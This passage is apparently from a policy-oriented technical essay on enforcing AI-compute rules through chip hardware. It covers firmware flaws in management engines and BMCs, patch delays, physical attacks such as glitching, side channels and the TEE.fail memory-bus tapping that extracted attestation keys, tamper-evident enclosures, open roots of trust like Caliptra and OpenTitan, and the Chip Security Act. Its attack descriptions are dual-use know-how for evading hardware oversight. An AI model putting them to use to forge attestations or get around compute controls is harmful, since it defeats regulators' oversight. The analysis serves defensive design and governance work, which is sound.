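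Nvidia's board that carries eight Hopper GPUs has a separate management controller. In early 2025, Nvidia disclosed that an administrator of the server's BMC could also gain administrator access to that controller. An intruder who had used the MegaRAC flaw on a server with such a board might therefore have been able to reach that controller. The same bulletin described a flaw in the GPU's own firmware that let a customer renting the GPU disable it. In November 2025, Nvidia disclosed 14 firmware flaws in the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. The worst, which required privileged access, exposed protected areas of the chip.

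These cases matter for enforcement even if the BMC has no part in it. A data-centre owner already has administrator access to the BMC and can install any firmware it accepts. A coprocessor that relied on the BMC for its clock signal, firmware or power readings would therefore be relying on the owner.

### How long repairs take

The company that wrote the code for a management engine or BMC typically sends a fix to the computer's manufacturer, which tests it and packages it with other firmware before releasing it to the owner. For example, Supermicro's *Intel Platform Update (IPU) Update 2026.1 February 2026* (2026) passes on Intel's fixes for the engine together with Supermicro's own BIOS updates. The dates below show how long some of these stages have taken.

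| Flaw | Starting point | Later point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT login | Intel discloses the flaw, May 2017 | CISA's deadline for updates, July 2022 | More than 5 years |
| EntrySign | Google reports the flaw, September 2024 | MSI announces an update for Zen 5, April 2025 | 7 months |
| MegaRAC login | AMI issues a fix, 11 March 2025 | CISA's deadline for updates, 16 July 2025 | 127 days |
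| TPM reference code | First companies notified, 20 April 2026 | Public disclosure and fixes from Intel, 11 August 2026 | 113 days |

These intervals measure different things, and none shows when a typical owner installed the update. Some delay in publishing a flaw is useful, because publishing it before fixes exist helps attackers. But even owners who install updates promptly can have to wait for a manufacturer to release them, and owners of unsupported machines may never get a fix.

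An AI regulator could speed up installation by naming a minimum firmware version in each licence, as Petrie and Aarne propose, but it would have to allow for delays that owners cannot control. Suppose licences lasted 90 days, every new licence required a fix from the day the chip company released it, and one server maker took 127 days to deliver the fix. If an owner had renewed just before the release, their chips would be idle for 37 days. If their licence was about to expire, the chips would be idle for almost all 127 days. Nvidia could avoid much of this delay by sending the coprocessor's firmware directly to owners, as it usually does with the GPU System Processor's firmware, which it includes with its driver.

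### Whether computers would be safer without the engine

Removing the engine would remove its flaws but weaken start-up security. Boot Guard and the checks on other components' firmware depend on the engine, as does the TPM on many PCs. Without the engine or an equivalent, malware that rewrites the BIOS can start before any security software and survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Many of the engine's flaws require administrator rights or physical access to exploit, and an attacker with either would find an unprotected BIOS an easier target.

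This is a good reason to have a processor that checks start-up code, but not to have the same processor also handle remote control and film licences. The EFF made much the same distinction in 2017 when it asked for a minimal version of the engine that kept Boot Guard. Intel's account of the ROM flaw supports the EFF's approach, since the features that survived were those that did not depend on the engine.

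### What applies to a narrower enforcement processor

The amount of trusted code matters because any part of it can contain a flaw. Suppose careful developers still leave one exploitable mistake in every 20,000 lines. A coprocessor with 400,000 lines of code would then have about 20 mistakes, and a coprocessor with 20,000 lines would have about one. The real rate depends on the programmers, the language and the testing, but a coprocessor that only checks licences needs far less code than one that also offers a remote desktop.

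Such a processor could avoid the largest group of flaws found in the engine. It would have no remote login to bypass, and it could accept licences as short files in a fixed format, which are much easier to check safely than general network traffic. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would benefit less, because it would also have to encrypt traffic, keep logs and analyse workloads. Putting licence checks in the GPU System Processor would help even less, because its firmware already manages most of the GPU.

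Keeping the firmware small would not have prevented the ROM flaw or EntrySign, because both were in short pieces of code that any enforcement processor would need in some form, one to protect its memory at start-up and the other to verify a signature. Designers would do better to use a standard hash function and have outsiders review the ROM before manufacture. They could also try to prove mathematically that the code does what it should, which is much more practical for a short program than for a whole management engine.

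An AI regulator would also need to interpret severity scores differently. Scores are lower for flaws that require administrator rights, on the assumption that most attackers lack them, but a data centre's owner already has them. The TPM flaw that Intel rated medium could let an owner send the regulator false attestations. For enforcement, it might therefore be more serious than the AMT login flaw, which scored 9.8 but gave the owner no new power over the machine.

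Flaws that only disable the processor would also matter more on AI chips. When AMT stops responding, a company temporarily loses remote management, but its employees can keep working. If a licensing coprocessor stops responding, the accelerator has to stop too, because otherwise owners could escape the rules by crashing the coprocessor. An outsider who could crash these coprocessors over a network could then shut down a whole data centre. The coprocessor should therefore accept messages only from its own host and keep honouring a valid licence after a restart.

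## Protection against an owner who opens the hardware

An owner with a laboratory can physically attack a coprocessor even if its firmware has no flaws. Most security processors offer limited protection against this. Their owners normally want them to work, so the designers mainly had to stop network attackers, or thieves with one device and little time. But the holder of a smuggled accelerator can keep it for years and buy spares to practise on, even if that ruins some of them.

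Current accelerators reflect the older assumption. Ansari cites a RAND report on Nvidia's H100, which found that its security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### The main kinds of physical attack

Glitching briefly disturbs a chip, usually by altering its voltage or with a laser, so that a calculation goes wrong. If the error affects a signature check, the chip may accept firmware it should have rejected. Petrie and Aarne describe glitching as the most common physical attack on secure boot.

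A side-channel attack takes measurements from a chip without altering it. The chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing, and an attacker may be able to work out a secret key from these variations. Bus tapping records the traffic on the wires between a processor and its memory chips. Circuit editing changes the chip itself, typically with a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rebuild microscopic wiring.

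| Attack | Equipment and cost | Does one success help with other chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Glitching | Commercially available tools | Usually not, since the attacker has to repeat it on each chip and perhaps at each start |
| Side-channel attack | Commercially available tools | Yes, if other chips share the stolen key or outsiders trust what it signs |
| Bus tapping | Under $1,000 in the cheapest published case | Yes, for the same reason |
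| Circuit editing | A specialised semiconductor laboratory | Usually not, since each chip needs its own edits |

A software flaw is worse than any of these physical attacks in one respect, because an owner who finds one can use it on every chip at almost no extra cost. A physical attack may require expensive research, and it also takes work on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes as its main opponent a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Unlocking 10,000 chips with that budget would cost $100,000 per chip, probably more than the chips are worth. If the same budget unlocked 100,000 chips, the cost would fall to $10,000 each, which could be well below their value.

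Circuit editing is also becoming harder. According to the same paper, the smallest features on advanced AI chips are too fine for most common editing machines to resolve. Ansari still expects states with specialised laboratories to succeed in editing individual chips, but considers editing thousands of them economically implausible.

### TEE.fail and the memory-bus studies

Three studies published within weeks of each other in 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025) showed that tapping a server's memory bus was much cheaper than most people had assumed. They targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas that confidential computing creates inside a processor. WireTap and Battering RAM attacked Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to the newer DDR5.

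*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes attack equipment they built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for this kind of attack was about $170,000.

The processors encrypt data before sending it to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore learn to recognise particular values without decrypting anything. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided this and also detected altered or replayed data, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up those protections on servers to cover up to a terabyte.

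With this equipment, the researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had every available update and passed Intel's own checks as fully trusted. With that one key, they could sign false reports for any machine, including one with no protection at all, at least until someone noticed and revoked the key. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier software attacks of this type.

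The researchers took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI workloads without protection, and they did not have to break into an Nvidia GPU. It worked because the main processor is supposed to attest to its connection to the GPU, and the researchers could now forge the main processor's reports.

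A regulator that tracked each GPU's identity would notice if one GPU responded to attestation requests for fifty. The regulator still could not be sure which machine the GPU was in or what software was controlling it. Licences would be less vulnerable than attestation, because a chip can check a licence with a public key and doesn't need to store a secret to do so. But if a regulator renewed licences based on attestation reports, a stolen attestation key could undermine the licences too.

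The same equipment would not work on the H100's own memory, which is inside the GPU's package and has no accessible wires on the circuit board. An attacker would have to open the package, which requires much better tools.

### The vendors' position and the response in 2026

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack affects its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but it treats such physical attacks as out of scope, as does AMD. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

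This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud, where the operator keeps strangers away from the servers, but it is much less help to people who use TEEs because they do not trust the operator. The researchers found several such cases among blockchain services. One, Secret, gave every participating server the same master key, so opening one server exposed the private data of the whole network.

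By 2026 some of these services had started checking where the hardware was in response. Some verify that a server belongs to a known cloud company, while others accept only specific processors they know are in secure buildings. Both methods assume that whoever runs the building is honest. An AI regulator could not assume this about a data centre owner who wants to evade the rules, unless inspectors visited the building.

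### Defences inside the chip

Glitch detectors work like the voltage monitors in Apple's Secure Enclave, and can reset the chip or clear its usage allowance. Designers can also repeat important checks and compare the results. If a glitch defeats one check 1% of the time, an attacker who tries once a second would need about 100 seconds on average. If the chip required three independent checks to pass, the odds would fall to one in a million and the average time would rise to more than 11 days. The checks are not independent if an attacker can time the same disturbance to hit all three, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends randomizing the timing.

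Some devices run the same program on two processors at once. IBM's 4770 security card does this and compares each pair of processors on every clock cycle. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, which would also limit the harm from a back door in one of them.

Designers defend against side-channel attacks by writing code that takes the same time whatever the key is and by adding circuits that even out or disguise the chip's power use. These measures take up space, and Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors budgeted for each distributed security block in the off-switch proposal would be enough to include them.

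A physically unclonable function (PUF) protects a key when the power is off. Tiny manufacturing variations make every chip slightly different, and the PUF measures them to recreate the key whenever the chip needs it, so someone who scans an unpowered chip finds no stored key. While the chip is using the key, though, the key still passes through wires and registers, where an attacker with the right equipment might read it.

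### IBM's coprocessors

Security cards for banks have faced physical attack for much longer than AI chips. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* traces how their defences developed. Early modules were metal boxes that erased their keys when someone opened the lid. Attackers could drill through the lid, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, then filled the boxes with epoxy resin. But someone posing as a maintenance engineer could scrape through the resin in a few minutes. IBM then wound a fine wire around the electronics, so that cutting into the resin would break the wire and erase the keys.

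The IBM 4758, from the late 1990s, replaced the wire with a flexible sheet containing four overlapping conductive patterns. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so anyone dissolving or scraping away the material would probably damage the sheet. The card also erased its keys if it became too cold, because chilled memory can keep its contents for minutes after losing power.

IBM put the tamper response in hardware because software would have reacted too slowly. The card might not have enough power left to erase its long-term flash memory, so it encrypted everything there and kept the key in a small battery-powered memory that it could clear almost instantly. Each card also generated its own secrets, so breaking one would not expose the others.

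FIPS 140 is the US government standard for devices of this kind. Its highest level, Level 4, covers detecting and responding to physical intrusion and to abnormal conditions such as extreme voltage or temperature. The 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate, as Smith, Perez and colleagues describe in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*.

In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Clayton and Bond, extracted keys from a 4758 without touching its enclosure. The card was running IBM's software for cash machines, and they found a sequence of permitted commands that made it export its keys. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* reports that they could collect the data they needed in one 10-minute session and finish the work elsewhere within days. The University of Cambridge pages attribute the attack entirely to faults in the software's specification,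 so the software was working as designed.

The Level 4 certificate did not cover that software. NIST's *Certificate #35* lists only the card and the first two layers of its start-up firmware. IBM corrected the problem, and Arnold (2002), writing on IBM's behalf in *Re*, said that nobody had reported a real attack using the method. A licensing coprocessor could fail in the same way. Even an excellent enclosure would not help if an owner could add to the usage allowance by using the coprocessor's commands in an unexpected order.

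IBM still sells cards of this type. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on the market with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public physical break of any of the four, but the manufacturers publish little about their defences. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

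### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

A sealed box traps heat, and the designers of the 4758 found that this limited how fast they could run its components. Even the current 4770 uses at most about 23 watts, while an Nvidia B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, roughly 50 times as much.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to get the heat out. A security layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could let air through metal foam that blocks any straight path for tools. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. All of these would need testing, since an attacker could try to get in through any opening or joint.

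An owner could also use repairs as cover for tampering, because technicians need to reach faulty parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops.

The bigger the enclosure, the more often someone will have a legitimate reason to open it. Suppose each accelerator has a 3% chance of needing repair in a year. An enclosure around one accelerator would probably stay shut for its whole working life, but one around a rack of 72 would have an 89% chance of containing at least one fault within a year. Designers could include spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where data has to be routed around a dead chip. However, large enclosures are quicker to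 design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip.

### Destroying a chip by mistake

After an intrusion, a damaged 4758 might still run its software, but it could no longer prove that it was genuine. This was enough protection for a bank, because the bank would stop trusting the card. An owner evading a usage rule could still compute on an accelerator that cannot prove it is genuine, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator as well as erase its keys.

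Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable a chip if its owner opens the hardware. Charged capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip, which might work as an addition to existing designs. Thousands of one-time switches inside the chip could permanently change and disable it, but manufacturers would have to build them in from the start. The most experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns out its circuits.

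A physical unclonable function (PUF) built into the enclosure wall could remove the need for a battery. Opening the wall would change the PUF's measurements, and the chip could no longer recreate the key that unlocks its firmware. But recreating a key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. If all chips used the same firmware, an owner who obtained one unlocked copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

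Any automatic response will sometimes be triggered by accident. IBM (2021) warns in the manual for its 4769 card that the card becomes permanently inoperable if tampering "or accident" triggers a sensor, or if someone removes battery power. For the 4770, IBM specifies limits on temperature, humidity and air pressure from the day of manufacture, and ships the card in an insulated box with gel packs.

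For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, the cost of false alarms would depend heavily on their rate:

| False alarms per accelerator per year | Accelerators destroyed per year | Yearly cost | Share of the original stock lost in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | $300,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 100 | $3 million | 0.4% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | About $30 million | 3.9% |

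Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases and perhaps 5% to satisfy a regulation. A false alarm rate of 1% would use up most of that 5%, before counting the cost of the enclosures. A cooling failure could also push a whole hall past its temperature limit and cause thousands of accelerators to destroy themselves on the same afternoon, a risk that an average rate doesn't show. A saboteur might cause such a failure.

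A milder response would lock the accelerator until an inspector had examined it and installed new keys. An honest owner would lose some working time instead of the hardware. But an owner who had deliberately opened the enclosure would still have a working chip to experiment on.

### Evidence and inspection, or full prevention

Tamper evidence avoids most of these drawbacks. It needs no self-destruct mechanism and usually no battery, and a false alarm leads to an inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, but defeating several kinds of seal on thousands of accelerators, on camera, would be much harder. Accelerators could also send a regular signal that all is well, and inspectors could check any that stopped sending it.

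Ansari argued in April 2026 that this is the right standard for AI hardware, dividing attackers into three groups. Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can address. Well-funded groups outside government could carry out glitching and side-channel attacks, but only selectively. States could do almost anything to a single chip but could not afford to do it to thousands. The hardware therefore has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups and, when a state cheats, leave traces that inspectors can find. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

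If inspectors examine *n* accelerators at random, and an owner has tampered with a fraction *p* of them, the chance of finding at least one tampered accelerator is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to 300 inspections in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators.

| Accelerators tampered with | Chance of detection if inspectors recognise all tampering | Chance if they recognise half |
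|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Tamper evidence works best when stealing one device's secrets gives the owner little power over the rest. Even mediocre inspectors would probably catch an owner who needs thousands of unrestricted accelerators for a secret training run, but they would probably miss one who needs only a single attestation key.

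Ansari's claim that attacking thousands of chips is too expensive is less well supported. Ansari doesn't estimate the cost per chip, and TEE.fail cut the accepted cost of one kind of attack by a factor of 170. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious because a state openly breaking a treaty might turn a successful attack into a routine process.

Inspection also requires access. It can work under a treaty whose members admit inspectors, or under a domestic rule that courts enforce, but inspectors will not reach smuggled chips in a hidden data centre. A regulator could stop renewing those chips' licences, but enforcement would then depend on how well the hardware resists tampering. The protection may not need to be unbreakable, since a smuggler has little reason to buy a chip that costs more to unlock than it is worth.

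Petrie and Aarne would start with tamper evidence and treat enclosures that could withstand an openly hostile state as a possible separate project. They suggest that governments may be better placed to judge whether such enclosures are feasible, because some of the relevant research is classified.

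## Designs that outsiders can inspect

An enclosure that stops a chip's owner from altering a coprocessor also stops the owner from seeing what the coprocessor does. A buyer would want to know that the coprocessor does not leak data or let someone else switch off the chip at will. A regulator would want to know that no hidden setting frees the owner from the rules. A rival state would want both assurances, since the same coprocessor would be in its own chips and its opponent's.

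Attestation alone cannot assure outsiders that a chip is running the approved firmware, because the chip measures its own firmware and signs the report. A chip altered in the factory could sign the hash of the approved firmware while running something else. Keeping the design secret doesn't assure them either, as the long argument over Intel's closed Management Engine shows. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for FlexHEG to be fully open source, with chip owners able to compile firmware updates from the published code.

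### From source code to installed keys

Publishing the code settles less than it may seem to, because a design goes through several more forms before it becomes a working chip.

| Layer | Evidence that outsiders can get | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Their own reading, tests and mathematical proofs | That reviewers noticed every flaw, including any that someone disguised as a mistake |
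| Compiled image | Their own build, if its hash matches the official one | The compiler |
| Circuit design | The published design and simulations of it | The factory's own components, and the software that turns the design into a layout |
| Manufactured chip | Microscope images of sample chips | The chips that nobody sampled |
| Installed keys | Witnesses in the factory and a public list of device certificates | That nobody kept a copy of a secret key |

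Checking the compiled image requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same compiler and settings gets an identical file. Even then, a doctored compiler can insert a back door that appears in no source code, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984. Building the code with several independently developed compilers makes this attack harder.

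Engineers describe a circuit in code. Software converts that code into logic gates and then into a layout, which the factory uses to make the chip. An outsider who has only the code cannot tell whether the layout matches it.

The public keys that a chip uses to check signatures are not secret, so outsiders can compare them with a published list. But the chip's own identity key has to stay secret, and nobody can prove that no copy exists. A factory with a copy could write a program that impersonates the chip. The chip could generate the key itself, as Apple's Secure Enclave does, but that only helps if the circuit that generates the key has no backdoor.

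Records of a chip's history can help fill some of these gaps. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a proposal by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna to provide evidence of where a device came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since. Such records would make it harder to swap chips in transit, but a rival state would still have to trust the companies that wrote them.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that companies can build into their own data-centre chips. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. The block gives the chip an identity, records the firmware the chip loads, and signs attestation reports. Version 2.0, from 2025, added an optional larger subsystem that can also manage firmware updates and recovery.

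The circuit design and the firmware are public, under a licence that lets anyone use them. In its specification, revised in July 2025, CHIPS Alliance (2024) asks companies to adopt the code unchanged, so that a review of one copy applies to all. Outside auditors have examined the circuit design, the ROM and the firmware. The developers wrote the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents most buffer overflows, the kind of mistake behind the worst flaws in Intel's engine in 2017.

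Caliptra is small. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the full subsystem, about 62% of them for cryptography, plus 585 kilobytes of memory. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, that comes to:

1.64 million × 4 + 585 × 1,024 × 8 × 6 ≈ 35 million transistors

This is about 0.04% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so an open root of trust is small enough to include in an AI chip.

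Anyone can contribute to the Caliptra project or use its design. But the four founding companies, all American, control the trademark and settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). A Chinese chip company could copy and modify the design, but would need the founders' permission to call the result Caliptra.

Caliptra can require two signatures on firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the device's owner, which would protect buyers from a manufacturer that secretly signs special firmware. Under a licensing rule, however, an owner could also withhold its signature to block an unwelcome update, so the regulator would still need licences that expire.

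It is less clear which products contain Caliptra. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in chips they design for their own clouds, and AMD in its server chips. Google says it pairs its Titan chips with Caliptra, and Axiado says the design of its server control chips includes it. But Menting's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* found in December 2025 that no vendor had announced a specific product line containing Caliptra. It also reported that Nvidia, although a founder of Caliptra, was still using its own closed root of trust in its GPUs.

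Much of a chip that includes Caliptra remains closed to outsiders. The specification leaves out the factory's components, the analogue circuits, the physical layout, and the testing and set-up that follow manufacture. The company that builds the chip also provides the noise source that Caliptra uses to make random numbers. If someone rigged that source, an attacker might be able to guess the chip's keys even if all the published code were correct.

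### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that started as a separate chip. Google began the project with partners including the chip makers Nuvoton and Winbond. The non-profit company lowRISC, which grew out of the University of Cambridge, maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing the Nuvoton-made chip were on sale. Google expected to start using OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026. Another partner, Rivos, announced in October 2025 that it had completed a version called Darjeeling for manufacture.

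The chip can check firmware with SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature scheme that the recent lattice results do not affect. A second generation will add lattice-based signatures. Caliptra's developers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for their own design.

Google reports that the project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, which exercise over 90% of the design. These tests do not show that the chip behaves correctly for every possible input, and a designer hiding a back door would make sure that ordinary tests never triggered it.

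Published designs also make physical testing easier for outsiders. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the German research institute opened OpenTitan chips with acid and precision milling, then attacked them with lasers and tried to extract keys through side channels. The catalogue of tests is public, so another laboratory can repeat the work on chips it buys. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, though. Its summary does not list which attacks succeeded, but the evaluation led to several hardening measures for future chips.

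OpenTitan's owners can take full control of its firmware, including when to update it. This answers the main complaint about Intel's Management Engine, but a regulator needs the opposite, because an owner with that power could install firmware that enforces no rules. A chip under an international agreement could use the same open circuits but give control of the firmware to a group of signers.

### What a proof about firmware covers

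Testing can cover only some inputs, because even a 32-byte licence file has 2^256 possible contents, far more than any computer could try. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover them all. A proof might show that the code that reads licences never writes outside the memory reserved for them, whatever the file contains. A small program then checks every step of the proof.

Nvidia has used this approach for some of its security firmware. It writes the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language with tools that can prove that code is free of whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows. Petrie and Aarne write only that the security logic on the small processors in Nvidia's GPUs "appears to be formally verified". Because the firmware is closed, outsiders can't rerun the proofs or see exactly which properties they cover. Caliptra's circuits have also undergone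 formal verification. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports that independent firms carried it out and that the project publishes its tests and coverage results with each release.

Formally proving code correct used to take too much work for most firmware. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which could reduce the work required.

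This is promising for a licensing coprocessor because its firmware could be short. The checking program would reject a false proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, but people still have to read the statement it proves and decide whether it is the one they need. A proof that AMD's microcode checker never misused memory would not have revealed EntrySign, because the code worked as intended but AMD had chosen the wrong function. IBM's 4758 also followed its specification when it exported its keys.

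A proof about a program applies to every identical copy, and comparing hashes shows whether two copies are identical. But Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that there is no known way to prove that two chips are the same. A factory could add a few transistors to a circuit whose design and firmware were both proved correct, and the proofs would no longer describe the chip.

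### An auditable guarantee processor

FlexHEG would keep the part that needs checking small. The guarantee processor would be simpler than an accelerator and its speed would matter less, so its designers could publish everything about it without giving away a chip company's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to gain confidence in the manufactured processor.

Inspectors could compare the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The usual method is to photograph the top layer of the chip under a scanning microscope, strip that layer off and repeat until nothing is left.

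Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that the user configures after manufacture by loading a file that defines its circuits. The public could audit this file. The chip is a regular grid of repeated parts, so an irregularity might be easier to spot. The manufacturer would also not know which part of the grid would handle the keys or the licence check, and users could keep rearranging the layout without changing what it does. This makes it impractical to plant many kinds of hidden circuit, although inspectors would still have to check the parts that load the configuration.

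The third idea is the majority vote between processors from different makers, which Petrie and Aarne also suggest as a defence against glitching. Suppose three makers each have a 5% chance of having let someone plant a back door, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least two of the three processors are compromised is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

With three processors voting, the risk that a back door controls the decision falls from 5% to 0.7%. But secrecy gets worse if all three see the same confidential data, because any one of them could leak it, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Petrie and Aarne also warn that extra processors could give a saboteur more ways to stop a chip. And voting cannot correct a flaw in the shared design, since all three processors would make the same mistake. The makers could write separate firmware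 to the same specification, but auditors would then have two more programs to check.

Rival states might find voting attractive because each could make one of the processors. With an open design, neither would have to buy a security chip from the other.

### How many chips to destroy

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample, and the same arithmetic applies as in inspections for tampering. If 1% of a large batch is altered, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include none of the altered ones is:

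0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

In other words, the inspectors would miss the alteration about one time in twenty, even if they recognised every altered chip they looked at.

The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to destroy for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The number rises quickly as alterations become rarer. The assumed prices are $20 for a separate guarantee processor and $30,000 for an accelerator with the processor built in, excluding the cost of imaging.

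| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy | Cost at $20 each | Cost at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $6,000 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $60,000 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $600,000 | $900 million |

A separate processor is therefore much cheaper to sample. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves after manufacture, then guard the rest of the batch until someone installed it. They should also sample each delivery separately, because a worldwide sample might miss altered chips if the manufacturer sent them all to one country. That country would find them quickly by testing a few chips from its own delivery.

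As with tampering by owners, inspecting a modest sample of chips would probably expose a scheme that needed thousands of altered ones. But Harack and colleagues point out that a spy might need only one altered chip, if it gave access to the unencrypted data of a whole group of accelerators. They consider it infeasible to guard against that by inspecting finished chips.

### Imaging at advanced process sizes

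Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a leading chip without destroying it. They are unsure whether even destructive imaging would work on the whole chip, which has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. Older and simpler chips are much easier to image. Harack and colleagues cite published images of Intel's 1990s Pentium that show individual logic gates, and they call for research on where the practical limit lies.

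A guarantee processor made on an older manufacturing process would be easier to inspect but slower. The lower speed conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's ideal of a processor fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU. If that took 1/192 of Blackwell's 208 billion transistors, the processor would need about 1.1 billion, compared with about 3 million in the first Pentium.

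Designers could assign keys, licences and logs to a small processor that inspectors could image, and have a larger machine elsewhere recheck samples of the computation. Harack and colleagues propose something similar for treaties, with simple verification hardware in each country's data centres and one shared data centre whose equipment both sides have verified. They think this could make rules on data-centre AI verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort.

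Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, and designers such as Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets that inspectors might learn. Their governments would probably also object for economic and military reasons. Older manufacturing processes are less sensitive, and more countries have factories that can run them.

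### An open block inside a closed chip

A perfect copy of Caliptra would not rule out hidden circuits elsewhere in an accelerator. In the simpler of Caliptra's two arrangements, the rest of the chip loads its own firmware and sends Caliptra the measurements to sign. If a hidden circuit in the closed part of the chip sent false measurements, Caliptra would sign them and the report would pass every check. The second arrangement, a larger subsystem, has more control over start-up, but the accelerator could still contain a hidden way to compute without permission.

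FlexHEG's interlock is meant to avoid this dependence. The accelerator could then stay closed, and inspectors would only have to verify the guarantee processor and the enclosure, and confirm that there is no other connection. That last check is difficult because a small transmitter is easy to hide.

The placement of the guarantee processor also involves a tradeoff between inspection and physical security. Petrie and Aarne note that signals inside the accelerator's chip are much harder to tamper with, and that a processor on the same chip is harder to leave out during manufacture. But it would then be made with the same advanced process as the accelerator, and outsiders cannot fully image chips made that way. A separate processor is easier to buy, sample and replace, but an owner can reach its wires more easily, so its security depends more on the enclosure. The built-in version looks better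 for a domestic rule, since the regulator may be willing to trust the chip's manufacturer. Rival states would probably have to accept the separate one and spend more on protecting its wires.

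## The dispute over tracking and remote disabling of AI chips

A buyer who has inspected a coprocessor and found nothing hidden may still object to the powers its published design gives someone else. In the United States, this argument has centred on the Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026. A chip can have tracking, licensing or a kill switch without the other two, though both sides tend to discuss them as if they came together.

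In reporting, a chip or software running beside it sends out information about the chip's location or condition. The chip keeps computing regardless of what the report contains, and an owner who objects to tracking can disconnect it.

If chips need a renewable licence to run, a regulator can stop even an offline chip by refusing to renew its licence. The chip can keep running until its current licence expires.

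A kill switch stops a chip on command. It could act within seconds, but a smuggler could block the command by keeping the chip offline. It is also the most dangerous of these powers to lose control of, because a thief with its key can shut down everyone else's chips, not just keep unlicensed ones running as with a stolen licensing key.

A licence comes closer to a kill switch the shorter it lasts, since a regulator that renews licences daily can stop any chip within a day by not renewing its licence. Automatic policy updates also come close to a kill switch if an update can set a chip's permitted computation to zero.

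### What the Chip Security Act requires

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US Congress on 8 May 2025. Its main provision would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before export or transfer abroad. Licensed exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user.

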